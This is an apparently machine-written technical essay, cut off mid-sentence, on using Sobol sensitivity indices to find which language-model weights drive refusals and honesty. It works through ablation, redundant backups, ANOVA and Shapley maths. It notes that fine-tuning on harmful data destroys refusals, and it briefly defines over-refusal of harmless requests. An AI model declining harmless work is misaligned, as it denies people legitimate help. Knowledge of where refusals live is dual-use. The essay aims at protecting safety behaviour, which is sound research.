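# Variance-based sensitivity indices for finding the weights behind a model's refusals and honesty, and the limits of attribution to single weights

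## What it means to locate a behaviour in a model's weights

Variance-based sensitivity analysis is a statistical method for finding which inputs matter most to a system's output. The analyst varies all the inputs at random and divides the resulting variance in the output among individual inputs and their combinations. Statisticians call these shares Sobol indices. In a neural network, the inputs can be the weights, which are the numbers learned in training. The output can be any single behaviour score, such as a chatbot's log-odds of refusing a dangerous request. The indices might then show which weights the refusals come from.

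As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a variance-based sensitivity analysis of the weights behind a model's refusals or honesty. Searches for Sobol or variance methods applied to refusal or safety returned no study of individual weights. They returned none for honesty either, though that absence is less certain. The case for or against the method therefore has to rest on related work and on a clear definition of "locating" a behaviour.

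### The parts of a language model

A weight, or parameter, is one trained number. A large language model has billions of them, arranged in matrices. The model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a score, the logit, for every token that could come next. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. At each token position the layers share a running list of numbers, the residual stream, and each layer adds to it twice. Guo, Du and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Importance*, write the two steps as

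$$\tilde{r}_\ell = r_\ell + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(\mathrm{LN}(r_\ell)), \qquad r_{\ell+1} = \tilde{r}_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(\mathrm{LN}(\tilde{r}_\ell)),$$

where $r_\ell$ is the stream as it enters layer $\ell$ and LN is a rescaling step.

The attention step moves information between token positions. It uses several attention heads in parallel, each with matrices that turn the stream into queries, keys and values. How well a query matches the keys at earlier positions determines how much of each value the head passes on, and a final matrix converts the result into an addition to the stream. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) step treats each position separately. It expands the stream into a longer list of intermediate values, the neurons, applies a nonlinear function and projects the result back. MLPs hold most of the weights. *From Understanding to Utilization* (2024), a survey, gives $8d^2$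 weights per layer for the MLP and $4d^2$ for attention, where $d$ is the width of the stream. At a width of 4,096, that is about 134 million weights for the MLP and 67 million for attention.

A model's weights stay the same for every prompt. Its activations are the numbers it computes from those weights for a particular prompt, and many experiments on "components" change activations rather than weights. Since every component adds to the same stream, the effect of changing a weight in layer 5 depends on how the weights in layer 20 process the altered sum. The effect of changing weights in both layers can therefore differ from the sum of the separate effects, and this difference is called an interaction.

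### Refusal and honesty as trained behaviours

Developers first train a model to predict the next token across a very large body of text. This pretraining gives the model its language and general knowledge, but whether it refuses harmful requests depends largely on later training (Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari, 2026, *Localizing Safety Alignment*). In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on example conversations, some of which end in a refusal. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and training shifts the first model towards answers with high predicted scores. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model directly on the compared pairs, without a second model to predict preferences.

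Safety training can use a modest amount of data. RealSafe-R1-7B, one of the models Zong and colleagues examined, was trained on roughly 15,000 safety examples. About two thirds were plainly harmful queries, and the rest were jailbreak prompts, which disguise or reframe a request to avoid a refusal. A common side effect of safety training is over-refusal, where the model also declines harmless requests that look like harmful ones.

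Honesty comes from the same training stages, in which developers supply or reward answers that admit uncertainty, correct a false premise or decline to invent a source. It is harder to identify than refusal, which usually has a recognisable form in the text. An answer is honest if it fits the information the network holds, so the same sentence can be honest from one model and dishonest from another. Honest answers also draw on facts learned in pretraining, and they probably depend on many weights that have no special connection with honesty.

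### Changed, necessary and sufficient weights

A claim that refusal "lives in" certain weights could mean that post-training changed them, that refusal depends on them, or that they would be enough to produce refusal in a model that lacks it. People often treat these claims as equivalent, but one can be true while another is false.

Change is the easiest to measure, since it only requires subtracting the old weights from the new. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) did this for a range of released models in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*. Reinforcement learning, in which they include DPO, left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged. The weights changed by reinforcement learning were spread across the layers, with a similar share in nearly every matrix. When the team repeated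 two of the training runs and updated only those weights, they got almost the same model.

The share of weights that count as unchanged depends, however, on how "unchanged" is defined. Mukherjee and colleagues treated two values as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) used a test fitted to the number format and found that 36% to 92% of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning. Models commonly run in BF16, a coarse 16-bit format, while the training software keeps a finer 32-bit copy of each weight. *SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared the two at each step of reinforcement learning on a 30-billion-parameter model and found that about 0.6% of the BF16 weights changed, while over 99% of the 32-bit copies did. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky,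 2026) attributes the gap to rounding. BF16 cannot represent a change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight's size. A weight of 0.1 would have to move by roughly 0.0004, which is more than a hundred times the typical step at the learning rate they used.

So the small set of changed weights is partly a result of rounding. The changes are still real, because the deployed model computes with the rounded values, and together they account for everything that training altered, including tone, formatting and mathematical skill as well as refusal. Unchanged weights can also matter to refusal, because it relies on general language ability, much of which predates post-training. Li, Su and colleagues (2026) note in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* that handling a harmful query takes this general ability as well as safety training.

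Weights are necessary for a behaviour if removing or disturbing them weakens it, so testing necessity means damaging the trained model and measuring the effect. To test whether weights are sufficient, experimenters copy them into a model that lacks the behaviour. Zong and colleagues copied selected weights from a safety-trained model into a counterpart with the same architecture but no safety training. They used only prompts that the safety-trained model refused and its counterpart answered. In one pair of models, copying all the MLP weights produced 27 refusals on 30 harmful prompts, compared with 10 for all the attention weights. Such a result shows only that the weights are sufficient in that recipient, which already had its language ability. Copying every changed weight would reproduce the safety-trained model exactly, so the test is informative only when the copied set is small.

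Weights can be necessary for a behaviour without being sufficient for it. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) describes earlier work that located sparse sets of weights whose removal weakened a model's safety behaviour. Freezing those weights during later fine-tuning did not preserve the behaviour. A plausible reason is that fine-tuning changed other weights, and so changed the inputs to the frozen ones.

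### Ablation, pruning and the problem of backups

The usual test of whether a weight or component is necessary for a behaviour is ablation, which means removing it, most simply by setting it to zero, and observing how the behaviour changes. A milder version for components replaces a component's activations with those it produces on another prompt, so that the rest of the network receives plausible numbers. Pruning is the same operation, but engineers use it to make a model smaller or faster by deleting weights that contribute little. They can remove scattered single weights or, in structured pruning, whole neurons, heads or blocks. For example, *A Systematic Study of Compression Ordering for Large Language Models* (2025) reports cutting 30% of the MLP neurons throughout a model. Testing every deletion would take far too long, so pruning methods mostly rely on local scores, which estimate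 a weight's importance from gradients, curvature or activations in the intact network.

Ablating components one at a time is known to miss redundant ones. Suppose that either of two components, A and B, can trigger a refusal. If only one is removed, the other still triggers the refusal, so an experimenter who tests each alone concludes that neither matters, even though removing both abolishes the refusal. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), a methods guide, calls this an OR circuit and contrasts it with an AND circuit, where the behaviour needs both components, so disrupting either one reveals that it matters.

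Something like the OR case does occur in real models. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, replaced the output of single layers in a 7-billion-parameter model while it completed factual statements. In their worked example, disrupting attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more to the correct answer. The compensation is seldom complete. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured it for every head of a smaller model over a million tokens and found that ablating a head caused a small but noticeable loss even when the rest of the network partly compensated. Single ablations should therefore understate a component's importance more often than they miss it altogether.

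The explanation is still in dispute. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that a "backup" need not be a spare part that switches on when the main one fails. They had four models judge statements true or false, found one or two neurons in each that carried more than half of the verdict, and gradually turned down the signal in those neurons. Of 81 downstream directions (neurons or similar units) that the signal could reach, 52 were counterweights. These had pushed against the signal in the intact model, and their opposition weakened in proportion to the signal.

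If that holds generally, ablation removes both a push and some of the resistance to it, and the measured loss is the difference. The result would also depend on how hard the experimenter pushes, which zeroing a component doesn't control. But the evidence covers only one kind of judgement at a single token, plus one circuit in the small model GPT-2. For refusal, *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (Prakash, Jie and colleagues, 2026) reports redundant features that stay dormant until earlier ones are suppressed, which sounds more like a backup than like resistance. Both mechanisms may well exist.

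Either account calls for disturbing several parts of the model in the same run. One way is to remove the part already found and search again. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models represent the difference between living and non-living things, did this with the circuits it had identified. The check gave evidence that these circuits were not an arbitrary choice among many equivalent ones, but it could miss a backup spread thinly over many connections.

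Testing all combinations is impossible in practice, because 7 billion weights form about 25 billion billion pairs and even more triples. Variance-based analysis samples combinations instead. If many weights vary at random together, some runs will damage both A and B, and the fall in the behaviour score in those runs is evidence of the interaction. The method then reports a first-order index for the variance in the score that a weight explains alone, and a total index that adds its interactions. In the OR case, the total index would be much larger than the first-order index. Estimating these indices for billions of weights is a separate, hard problem and may not be feasible.

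### Why people want to know, and what exists so far

The most common reason to locate a behaviour in a model's weights is to protect it. Fine-tuning a model for a new task can erode its refusals even when the new data look harmless, and a developer who knew which weights mattered could shield them. *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (Qi, 2026) reports that a method of this kind kept the loss of safety within 1% over 1,000 steps of fine-tuning. This seems to conflict with the earlier work, in which freezing weights failed, though the two efforts may have picked different weights and used different fine-tuning data. *AlignGuard-LoRA* (2025) has the same aim and finds the sensitive weights with Fisher information, a local score.

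Someone who compresses a model, by pruning it or storing its weights less precisely, would also like to preserve the weights that refusal and honesty depend on. Interactions between weights matter a great deal here, because compression disturbs a large share of them at once and can disable a component together with its backup. An auditor might want to check whether a modified copy of a model still has the components that produce its refusals, without relying only on test prompts. That would require a map of those components that stays accurate across different sets of prompts.

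Existing studies each supply part of what a Sobol analysis of refusal would need. The survey *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021) describes a 2006 proposal to vary a network's weights and remove neurons whose weights contributed less than 5% of the output variance. In *Scalable extensions to given-data Sobol' index estimators*, Portone, Debusschere and colleagues (2025) computed first-order indices, but not total indices, for every weight of two small image networks, with 10,696 and 174,128 weights, to decide which weights need more precise hardware. Guo and colleagues applied Sobol-style indices to language models, but they perturbed the activations of whole attention and MLP layers and used tasks such as recalling facts.

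Researchers have used local scores to rank individual weights by their part in refusal. Li and colleagues ran each of several such methods on ten different sets of harmful prompts, and the resulting regions only partly overlapped. They conclude that either a well-defined safety region does not exist or current methods cannot reliably find it.

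## How output variance is divided among weights

Sobol indices extend the analysis of variance (ANOVA), which statisticians developed for farm trials in the 1920s. Owen (2016), in *Sobol’ Indices*, introduces ANOVA with an invented table of potato yields for three fertilisers and four varieties. The mean of the twelve yields is 123.0 kg. Yields average 19.4 kg above this mean with the third fertiliser and 17.6 kg below it with the third variety. If these effects added up, the third variety grown with the third fertiliser would yield 124.8 kg. The yield in the table is 111.9 kg, and the difference of −12.9 kg is the interaction.

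The same arithmetic works for a network, with weights in place of fertiliser and variety and the behaviour score in place of the yield. For a fixed set of prompts, the score is $Y = f(w_1, \dots, w_d)$, where $w_1, \dots, w_d$ are the weights. The analyst picks a perturbation distribution, a rule for changing the weights at random, so $Y$ becomes a random quantity with a mean and a variance. The standard method also needs the changes to be independent, so that knowing how one weight changed gives no information about how the others changed.

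### A mean, single-weight terms and interactions

The decomposition writes the score as a sum of terms that depend on no weights, one weight, two weights and so on:

$$f(w) = f_0 + \sum_i f_i(w_i) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(w_i, w_j) + \cdots + f_{12\dots d}(w_1, \dots, w_d).$$

Each term is an average with all the smaller terms subtracted:

$$f_0 = E[Y], \qquad f_i = E[Y \mid w_i] - f_0, \qquad f_{ij} = E[Y \mid w_i, w_j] - f_i - f_j - f_0.$$

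Here $E[Y \mid w_i]$ is the mean score when weight $i$ has a given value and all the others vary. Terms for three or more weights follow the same pattern. A model with $d$ weights has $2^d$ terms in total, so ten weights give 1,024.

A function can be written as such a sum in many ways, because part of $f_1$ could move into $f_{12}$ without changing the total. The sum becomes unique if each term must average to zero over any one of its weights. *A structure theorem for Boolean functions with small total influences* (2010), which credits the expansion to Hoeffding's 1948 work, explains why this condition is enough. Averaging the score over every weight outside a chosen set removes all the terms that contain an outside weight and leaves the sum of the terms within the set. Choosing the empty set determines $f_0$, then choosing each single weight determines each $f_i$, and then choosing each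 pair determines each pair term.

The mathematician Ilya Sobol' derived the same decomposition in a different way in 1969. According to Razavi, Panigrahi and Abbasnezhad (2026), in *Ilya M. Sobol’ (1926–2025)*, the question behind his work was how much of the uncertainty in a model's output each uncertain input causes. Sobol' (1990), in *On sensitivity estimation for nonlinear mathematical models*, proved the decomposition theorem and proposed an algorithm for estimating the output's sensitivity to any group of inputs.

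### Why the shares sum to one

To get from the score to its variance, subtract $f_0$ from both sides, square them and take the mean. The right-hand side then contains the mean square of every term, plus the products of different terms. Independence makes all these products average to zero. Take $f_1 f_{12}$ as an example. Hold $w_1$ at some value and average over $w_2$. Since the changes are independent, $w_2$ has the same distribution whatever the value of $w_1$, so $f_{12}$ averages to zero and so does the product. The argument works for any two different terms, because one of them always contains a weight that the other lacks. What remains is

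$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \sum_i V_i + \sum_{i<j} V_{ij} + \cdots + V_{12\dots d},$$

where each $V$ is the variance of the matching term. Dividing by $\mathrm{Var}(Y)$ gives shares that are never negative and sum to one.

When inputs are dependent, the variances of the terms no longer add up to the total, even for very simple functions. Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, show this with a weighted sum of two correlated inputs, for which the usual formulas also produce an interaction term that the function doesn't have. Statisticians have devised decompositions for dependent inputs, but these can give an input negative importance, which would rank it below an input that the function ignores. These decompositions also fail when some combinations of inputs never occur, as would happen if an experimenter never switched off two particular weights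 together for fear of wrecking the model.

In a study of rivers, rainfall and water level are unavoidably correlated, but a researcher studying a network chooses the perturbations to its weights and can make them independent. The weights can still interact to any degree in producing the score, because only the perturbations are independent.

### First-order, total and grouped indices

The first-order index of weight $i$ is the share of variance that belongs to its own term:

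$$S_i = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(E[Y \mid w_i])}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}.$$

The first-order index $S_i = V_i/\mathrm{Var}(Y)$ measures how much the average score moves as $w_i$ changes, as a share of the score's total variance. The pair index $S_{ij} = V_{ij}/\mathrm{Var}(Y)$ is the share due to the interaction of $w_i$ and $w_j$, beyond their separate effects.

Homma and Saltelli (1996), in *Importance measures in global sensitivity analysis of nonlinear models*, introduced the total index, which they called the "total effect". With $w_{-i}$ standing for all the weights except $i$, it is

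$$T_i = \frac{E[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid w_{-i})]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}.$$

Once the other weights have fixed values, every term without $w_i$ is constant, so any remaining variance must come from terms that contain $w_i$. $T_i$ is therefore the sum of $S_i$ and all the interaction shares that involve $w_i$. If $T_i$ is zero, the weight has no effect on the score anywhere in the range of the perturbations, but a weight whose $S_i$ is zero could still matter a great deal in combination with others.

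The first-order indices sum to at most one, and the remaining share of the variance is due to interactions. In some physical models this share is small. In *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice*, Francom and Nachtsheim (2025) analysed a ten-parameter model of material strength in which one parameter explained about 70% of the variance on its own, while the largest interaction explained 6%. A ranking by $S_i$ would be adequate there. In *Global sensitivity indices for nonlinear mathematical models and their Monte Carlo estimates*, Sobol′ (2001) warns that such a ranking is inadequate when the sum falls well below one. He gives the example of a process whose output depends on compounds of two chemical elements, where the index for the pair can be far larger than the index for either element.

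The total indices sum to at least one, because each interaction counts once for every weight in it. Owen calls this sum the mean dimension. It is the average number of inputs in a term, with each term weighted by its variance. For one function of 500 inputs he reports a value of about 1.005, so a large number of inputs does not by itself imply much interaction. It is unknown whether refusal in a language model is close to that additive.

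Grouped indices apply the same definitions to a set of weights that the analyst perturbs together, such as those in an attention head. With three weights, the first-order index of the group $\{1,2\}$ is $S_1 + S_2 + S_{12}$, where $S_{12}$ is the interaction between the two weights. The group's total index also includes interactions with weights outside the group, and equals $1 - S_3$. Francom and Nachtsheim note that it is enough for the groups to be independent of each other, so perturbations to weights within a group may be correlated.

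Sobol′ also used the total index to decide which inputs an analyst can hold constant. If a group has a small total index $T$, replacing its inputs with constants usually adds little error. As a share of the output variance, the error is at least $T$, and for constants drawn at random it is below $3T$ more than half the time. This doesn't guarantee that the group can be pruned safely, because pruning sets every weight in it to zero, and zero could be one of the choices that give a larger error.

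### Two weights that produce a refusal

To see what the indices measure, suppose that a model's refusals depend on two independent weights, each on or off with probability 1/2. Let $Y$ be 1 if the model refuses and 0 if it complies.

Suppose first that refusal needs both weights (AND). One of the four equally likely settings gives a refusal, so the mean is 1/4 and the variance is $1/4 \times 3/4 = 3/16$. The mean score is 1/2 with $w_1$ on and 0 with $w_1$ off. The variance of these two means is 1/16, so $S_1 = 1/3$. For the total index, we fix $w_2$ instead. If $w_2$ is on, the score depends on $w_1$ and has a variance of 1/4, but if $w_2$ is off, the score is always 0. The average variance is 1/8, so $T_1 = 2/3$. The other weight has the same indices by symmetry, and the remaining 1/3 of the variance comes from the interaction between the two weights.

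If either weight is sufficient (OR), the mean score rises to 3/4. It is 1 with $w_1$ on and 1/2 with $w_1$ off. Both this gap and the overall variance are the same as under AND, so every index is the same too.

Under the XOR rule, the model refuses if exactly one of the two weights is on. Knowing $w_1$ alone doesn't help predict the outcome, because the chance of a refusal is 1/2 either way. Once $w_2$ is fixed, though, $w_1$ determines the outcome, so all of the variance comes from the interaction. XOR is more a limiting case than a likely design for refusal, but it shows that a first-order ranking can completely miss weights that together determine the output.

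| Refusal rule | Mean score | Variance | $S$ of each weight | $T$ of each weight | Pair index | Score after removing one weight from the intact model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1/4 | 3/16 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | falls from 1 to 0 |
| OR | 3/4 | 3/16 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | stays at 1 |
| XOR | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | rises from 0 to 1 |

The last column shows the result of ordinary ablation, which scores both OR weights at zero. The random perturbations also include cases where $w_2$ is already off. In those cases $w_1$ determines whether the model refuses, so its indices are well above zero.

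Real circuit-finding methods have the same trouble with OR. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) tested three of them on a toy transformer with one layer and two attention heads, either of which was enough to produce the output. Two methods found only one head, and the third, which uses gradients, found neither. When one input to an OR is fully on, a small change in the other has no effect, so the gradient for that other input is zero.

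The gap between first-order and total indices widens when more than two weights are redundant. Suppose that any one of ten weights is enough for a refusal, with the same switching probability. By the formulas above, each weight has a first-order index of 1/1,023, or about 0.1%, and a total index of 512/1,023, or about 50%. Anyone ranking by first-order indices would probably dismiss all ten. But the model refuses in 1,023 of the 1,024 possible settings, so the variance of the score is only about 0.001. The indices are shares of this variance and don't show its size, so they are hard to interpret without it.

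### What squaring removes

At a switching probability of 1/2, the indices are the same whether both weights are needed or either one is enough, a difference that matters for protecting refusals. The indices would differ at other switching probabilities. The mean score would also distinguish the two rules, since it is 1/4 when both weights are needed and 3/4 when either is enough, as would the single ablations in the table.

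Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, distinguish AND, OR and additive connections by ablating in both directions. They show that disrupting parts of an intact run reveals every input to an AND but not every input to an OR, while restoring parts to a disrupted run reveals every input to an OR but not every input to an AND. Connections that appear only under disruption therefore belong to ANDs, those that appear only under restoration belong to ORs, and purely additive connections appear under both. In the language models they studied, ORs typically joined backup paths for the same function, and ANDs joined paths for different functions that were all necessary.

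Variance-based indices also don't show the direction of a single weight's effect. If the AND example is changed so that the model refuses only when $w_1$ is on and $w_2$ is off, the second weight suppresses refusals, yet both weights still have $S = 1/3$ and $T = 2/3$. A ranking by total index would therefore mix weights that produce refusals with weights that suppress them. This matters in practice if trained networks contain many counterweights of the kind Ahmad and colleagues describe. Comparing the mean score with a weight on and off gives the direction of its average effect, and in principle this takes little computation.

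Francom and Nachtsheim mention the more general drawback that variance is only one summary of how an output varies. Two weights could have equal indices even if one shifts the log-odds of refusal slightly on most runs and the other causes a rare collapse. The rare collapse probably matters more for safety.

### On/off weights and the Walsh expansion

For weights that are simply on or off, the decomposition coincides with a standard tool of theoretical computer science, the Fourier or Walsh expansion. Let $x_i$ be 1 if weight $i$ is on and 0 if it is off. For each set $u$ of weights, the parity function

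$$\chi_u(x) = (-1)^{\sum_{i \in u} x_i}$$

equals 1 if an even number of weights in $u$ are on and −1 if the number is odd. Any function of on/off inputs is a unique weighted sum of parity functions, $f(x) = \sum_u \hat f(u)\,\chi_u(x)$. The coefficient $\hat f(u)$ is the average of $f(x)\,\chi_u(x)$ over all settings.

*Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2025) shows that if the inputs are independent and each is on with probability 1/2, every term of the ANOVA decomposition is a Walsh coefficient times a parity function, $f_u = \hat f(u)\,\chi_u$. A parity function squares to 1, so the term's variance is $\hat f(u)^2$. A Sobol index is then a squared Walsh coefficient divided by the sum of all the squared coefficients except $\hat f(\varnothing)^2$, which is the square of the mean.

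Written out this way, the three rules are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{AND} &= \tfrac14 - \tfrac14\chi_1 - \tfrac14\chi_2 + \tfrac14\chi_{12},\\
\text{OR} &= \tfrac34 - \tfrac14\chi_1 - \tfrac14\chi_2 - \tfrac14\chi_{12},\\
\text{XOR} &= \tfrac12 - \tfrac12\chi_{12}.
\end{aligned}$$

AND and OR differ only in their mean and in the sign of the pair coefficient. Variance-based indices use squared coefficients, which have lost that sign, so they are the same for both functions. Estimating the coefficients directly would preserve the difference.

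The total index also has a counterpart here, the influence of an input, which is the probability that flipping the input flips the output. *Partial Information Decomposition of Boolean Functions* (2020) expresses influence as a sum of squared coefficients over all sets that contain the input. Under AND, flipping $w_1$ changes the output only if $w_2$ is on, so the influence of $w_1$ is 1/2. Under XOR it is 1. For a score that is either refuse or comply, when each weight is on with probability 1/2, the total index is the influence divided by four times the variance, which again gives 2/3 for AND and 1 for XOR.

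The connection holds in a modified form if the analyst scales weights down by varying amounts instead of switching them fully on or off. *A note on the Sobol' indices and interactive criteria* (Grabisch and Labreuche, 2016) lets each input take any value between 0 and 1 with equal probability and extends the function smoothly between its values at 0 and 1, so that AND becomes the product $w_1 w_2$. Each squared coefficient then shrinks by a factor of three for every input in the set, so interaction terms shrink more than single-input terms. In the AND example, $S$ rises from 1/3 to 3/7 for each weight, and the pair index drops from 1/3 to 1/7. The refusal rule gives the same outputs as before when each weight is fully on or off, so the change comes entirely from the kind of perturbation.

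Researchers have estimated Walsh coefficients for language models, but not for the weights behind refusal. *SPEX* (2025) masks parts of a model's input, such as words in a prompt, and reports that most coefficients are close to zero and that the large ones involve few parts. *ProxySPEX* (2025) applies a related method to whole attention heads in the chat model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as it answers school-level questions on US history. Interactions, especially those between heads in the same layer, account for a markedly larger share of the squared coefficients in the deeper layers. If the same is true of refusal, first-order indices would miss more in deep layers than in shallow ones.

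### Sharing out the interactions with Shapley effects

First-order indices leave out interactions, and total indices count them more than once. Owen proposed a measure that avoids both problems, and Song, Nelson and Staum named it the Shapley effect in *Shapley effects for global sensitivity analysis* (2016). It divides variance by adapting a rule from game theory for dividing a team's earnings. In an example from Owen's lecture, three people, A, B and C, can each earn 4 million francs alone. The pairs AB, AC and BC can earn 9, 10 and 11 million, and all three together can earn 15 million. Under the Shapley rule, each person gets the average amount they add on joining the team, taken over every possible joining order. A gets 4.5 million, B gets 5 million and C gets 5.5 million.

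For sensitivity analysis, the members of the team are weights, and a group of weights "earns" the variance that it explains. With independent perturbations the result is simple: every interaction is split equally among its members. If $|u|$ is the number of weights in a set $u$, the effect as a share of the variance is

$$\mathrm{Sh}_i = \frac{1}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)} \sum_{u \ni i} \frac{V_u}{|u|}.$$

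Owen and Prieur note that a weight's Shapley effect always lies between its first-order and total indices. The effects sum to one, so they rank the weights and give each a definite share of the output variance.

Shapley effects do not distinguish between types of dependence. Under AND, each weight gets its own 1/3 of the variance plus half of the pair's 1/3, for a total of 1/2. OR gives the same result. Under XOR, the interaction accounts for all the variance, and each weight gets half of it. Two weights that simply added their effects with equal strength would also get 1/2 each. In the example with ten redundant weights, every weight has a Shapley effect of 1/10, as if each made a separate contribution of the same size. Rabitti and Borgonovo's *A Shapley--Owen Index for Interaction Quantification* makes the general point that Shapley effects carry no information about interactions, and proposes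 an extended index to supply it. For locating refusal, reporting $S_i$ and $T_i$ side by side seems more useful than reporting the Shapley effect alone, because a gap between them shows that a weight acts jointly with other weights or has backups.

Shapley effects are most attractive when inputs are dependent, since they remain non-negative and still sum to the full variance. However, they can assign part of the variance to an input that has no effect on the output. Owen and Prieur give an example in which the score equals the first input, and a second input has no effect on the score but has a correlation of $\rho$ with the first. The second input receives $\rho^2/2$ of the variance, or 32% at a correlation of 0.8. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) lists this as a drawback of the method, along with the fact that it can't separate interaction from dependence.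 If an analyst tended to switch off neighbouring weights together, a weight with no part in refusal could have a large Shapley effect because of its neighbour. If the analyst perturbs the weights independently, a weight that never affects the score has a Shapley effect of zero.

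## Choosing the perturbation and the behaviour score

The weights of a trained network are fixed numbers with no variance, so an analyst must choose a perturbation distribution before computing a sensitivity index. For a river model, the variation in rainfall can be taken from past records, but no such records exist for weights. Two reasonable distributions can produce opposite rankings of the same weights, and so can two different behaviour scores.

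### Noise, switching off and replacement

The simplest rule is to add Gaussian noise of the same size to every weight. Portone and colleagues used it to model analogue chips, which store weights as electrical conductances and never set them exactly right. The indices therefore have a practical use, since real hardware makes these errors. In their larger network, the error had a standard deviation of 2.5% of the maximum conductance and lowered average accuracy from 88.9% to about 68%. Only 1,205 first-order indices stood out from the sampling noise, and they added up to 0.28. Portone and colleagues think that interactions probably explain much of the remaining variance, though weights with indices too small to detect could also contribute.

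Another option is noise proportional to each weight's size. Rounding error in formats such as BF16 scales this way, so proportional noise suits studies of which weights to keep at high precision when compressing a model. Switching from equal to proportional noise can reverse the ranking of two weights. When the noise is small, the score changes almost linearly with each weight, and a weight's contribution to the variance is its squared slope multiplied by the variance of its noise. For example, if one weight is 1.0 with a slope of 1 and another is 0.1 with a slope of 5, the smaller weight contributes 25 times as much variance as the larger one under equal noise, but a quarter as much under proportional noise.

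Switching weights off at random shows which weights the behaviour needs, which makes it the natural choice for pruning. Replacing a weight's value with its value in another model, such as the same model before safety training, shows which of the changes made by training account for the difference in behaviour (a later section covers such transplants). A weight with the same value in both models has an index of zero, even if refusal depends heavily on it.

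Researchers have tested how random noise affects refusals, but without dividing the effect among weights. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, perturbed all the weights of four chat models at once, with noise scaled to the size of each layer's weights. Refusals held steady up to a certain distance from the original model and then dropped abruptly, while performance on ordinary tasks declined gradually from the start. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes the same abrupt drop. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, found plateaus for mathematics, coding and general knowledge too, so the pattern may not be specific to safety. In a Sobol analysis, weak noise may therefore leave no variance to divide among the weights. Noise strong enough to push models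 past the drop would produce plenty of variance, but most of it would reflect which runs happened to pass that point.

Random noise also poorly predicts the effects of fine-tuning, the main threat from which developers want to protect refusals. In one model, Chen and colleagues found that fine-tuning on data like the original training data had much the same effect as random noise of equal size, but fine-tuning on harmful data destroyed refusals with a much smaller change to the weights and left other abilities intact. *AsFT* (2025) likewise reports that how far a model's weights can move before it becomes unsafe depends strongly on the direction. To find which weights to shield, an analyst would need perturbations that resemble fine-tuning updates. These updates change many weights in a coordinated way, but the standard indices require weights to be perturbed independently.

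### How often to switch a weight off

In the earlier two-weight example, each weight was on half the time. Suppose instead that each stays on with probability 0.9, which keeps most runs close to the intact model.

If refusal needs both weights (AND), the mean score is $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$ and the variance is $0.81 \times 0.19 = 0.1539$. The mean score is 0.9 when $w_1$ is on and 0 when it is off, and the variance of these two means is $0.9^2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.0729$, so $S_1 = 0.0729/0.1539 = 0.474$. The interaction contributes 0.0081, or 0.053 of the total variance.

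If either weight is enough for refusal (OR), the model complies only when both are off, which happens in 1% of runs, so the variance of the score is 0.0099. The mean score is 1 with $w_1$ on and 0.9 with $w_1$ off, so the variance of the means is $0.1^2 \times 0.09 = 0.0009$ and $S_1 = 0.091$. The interaction variance is again 0.0081, but this is now 0.818 of the total.

| Refusal rule | Probability that a weight stays on | Variance | $S$ of each weight | $T$ of each weight | Pair index |
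|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0.5 | 0.188 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| OR | 0.5 | 0.188 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| AND | 0.9 | 0.154 | 0.474 | 0.526 | 0.053 |
| OR | 0.9 | 0.010 | 0.091 | 0.909 | 0.818 |

So the indices can distinguish the two rules if the perturbations stay near the intact model. Redundancy then appears as interaction, because each OR weight matters only in the rare runs where its backup is off. If $p$ is the probability that a weight stays on, the pair index is $(1-p)/(1+p)$ for AND and $p/(2-p)$ for OR. As $p$ approaches 1, the AND index tends to 0 and the OR index tends to 1.

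Changing $p$ can also change the ranking of the weights. Suppose a network has an OR pair and a third weight that adds 0.4 to the score whenever it is on, regardless of the pair. With $p = 0.5$, the third weight's first-order and total indices are both 0.18, while each OR weight has a first-order index of 0.27 and a total index of 0.55. With $p = 0.9$, the third weight's indices rise to 0.59, while those of each OR weight fall to 0.04 and 0.37. The third weight moves from last to first on both indices, although the network is the same.

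Keeping a larger set of weights intact requires $p$ to be much closer to 1. At $p = 0.9$, both weights of a pair stay on in 81% of runs, but a set of 1,000 weights would practically never be intact. To keep all 1,000 on in 81% of runs, the analyst could switch each weight off only about once in 4,700 runs. Two particular weights would then be off together less than once in 20 million runs. Staying near the trained model makes redundancy stand out in the indices, but the runs that reveal it become extremely rare.

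### Log-odds, refusal rates and graded answers

A good behaviour score would be sensitive to small changes in the model's tendency to refuse and would also reflect what the model writes, but the common scores do one of these better than the other.

Refusal log-odds register small changes. *Steering to Say No* (2026), a study of models that process both images and text, calculates them from the first token of the answer:

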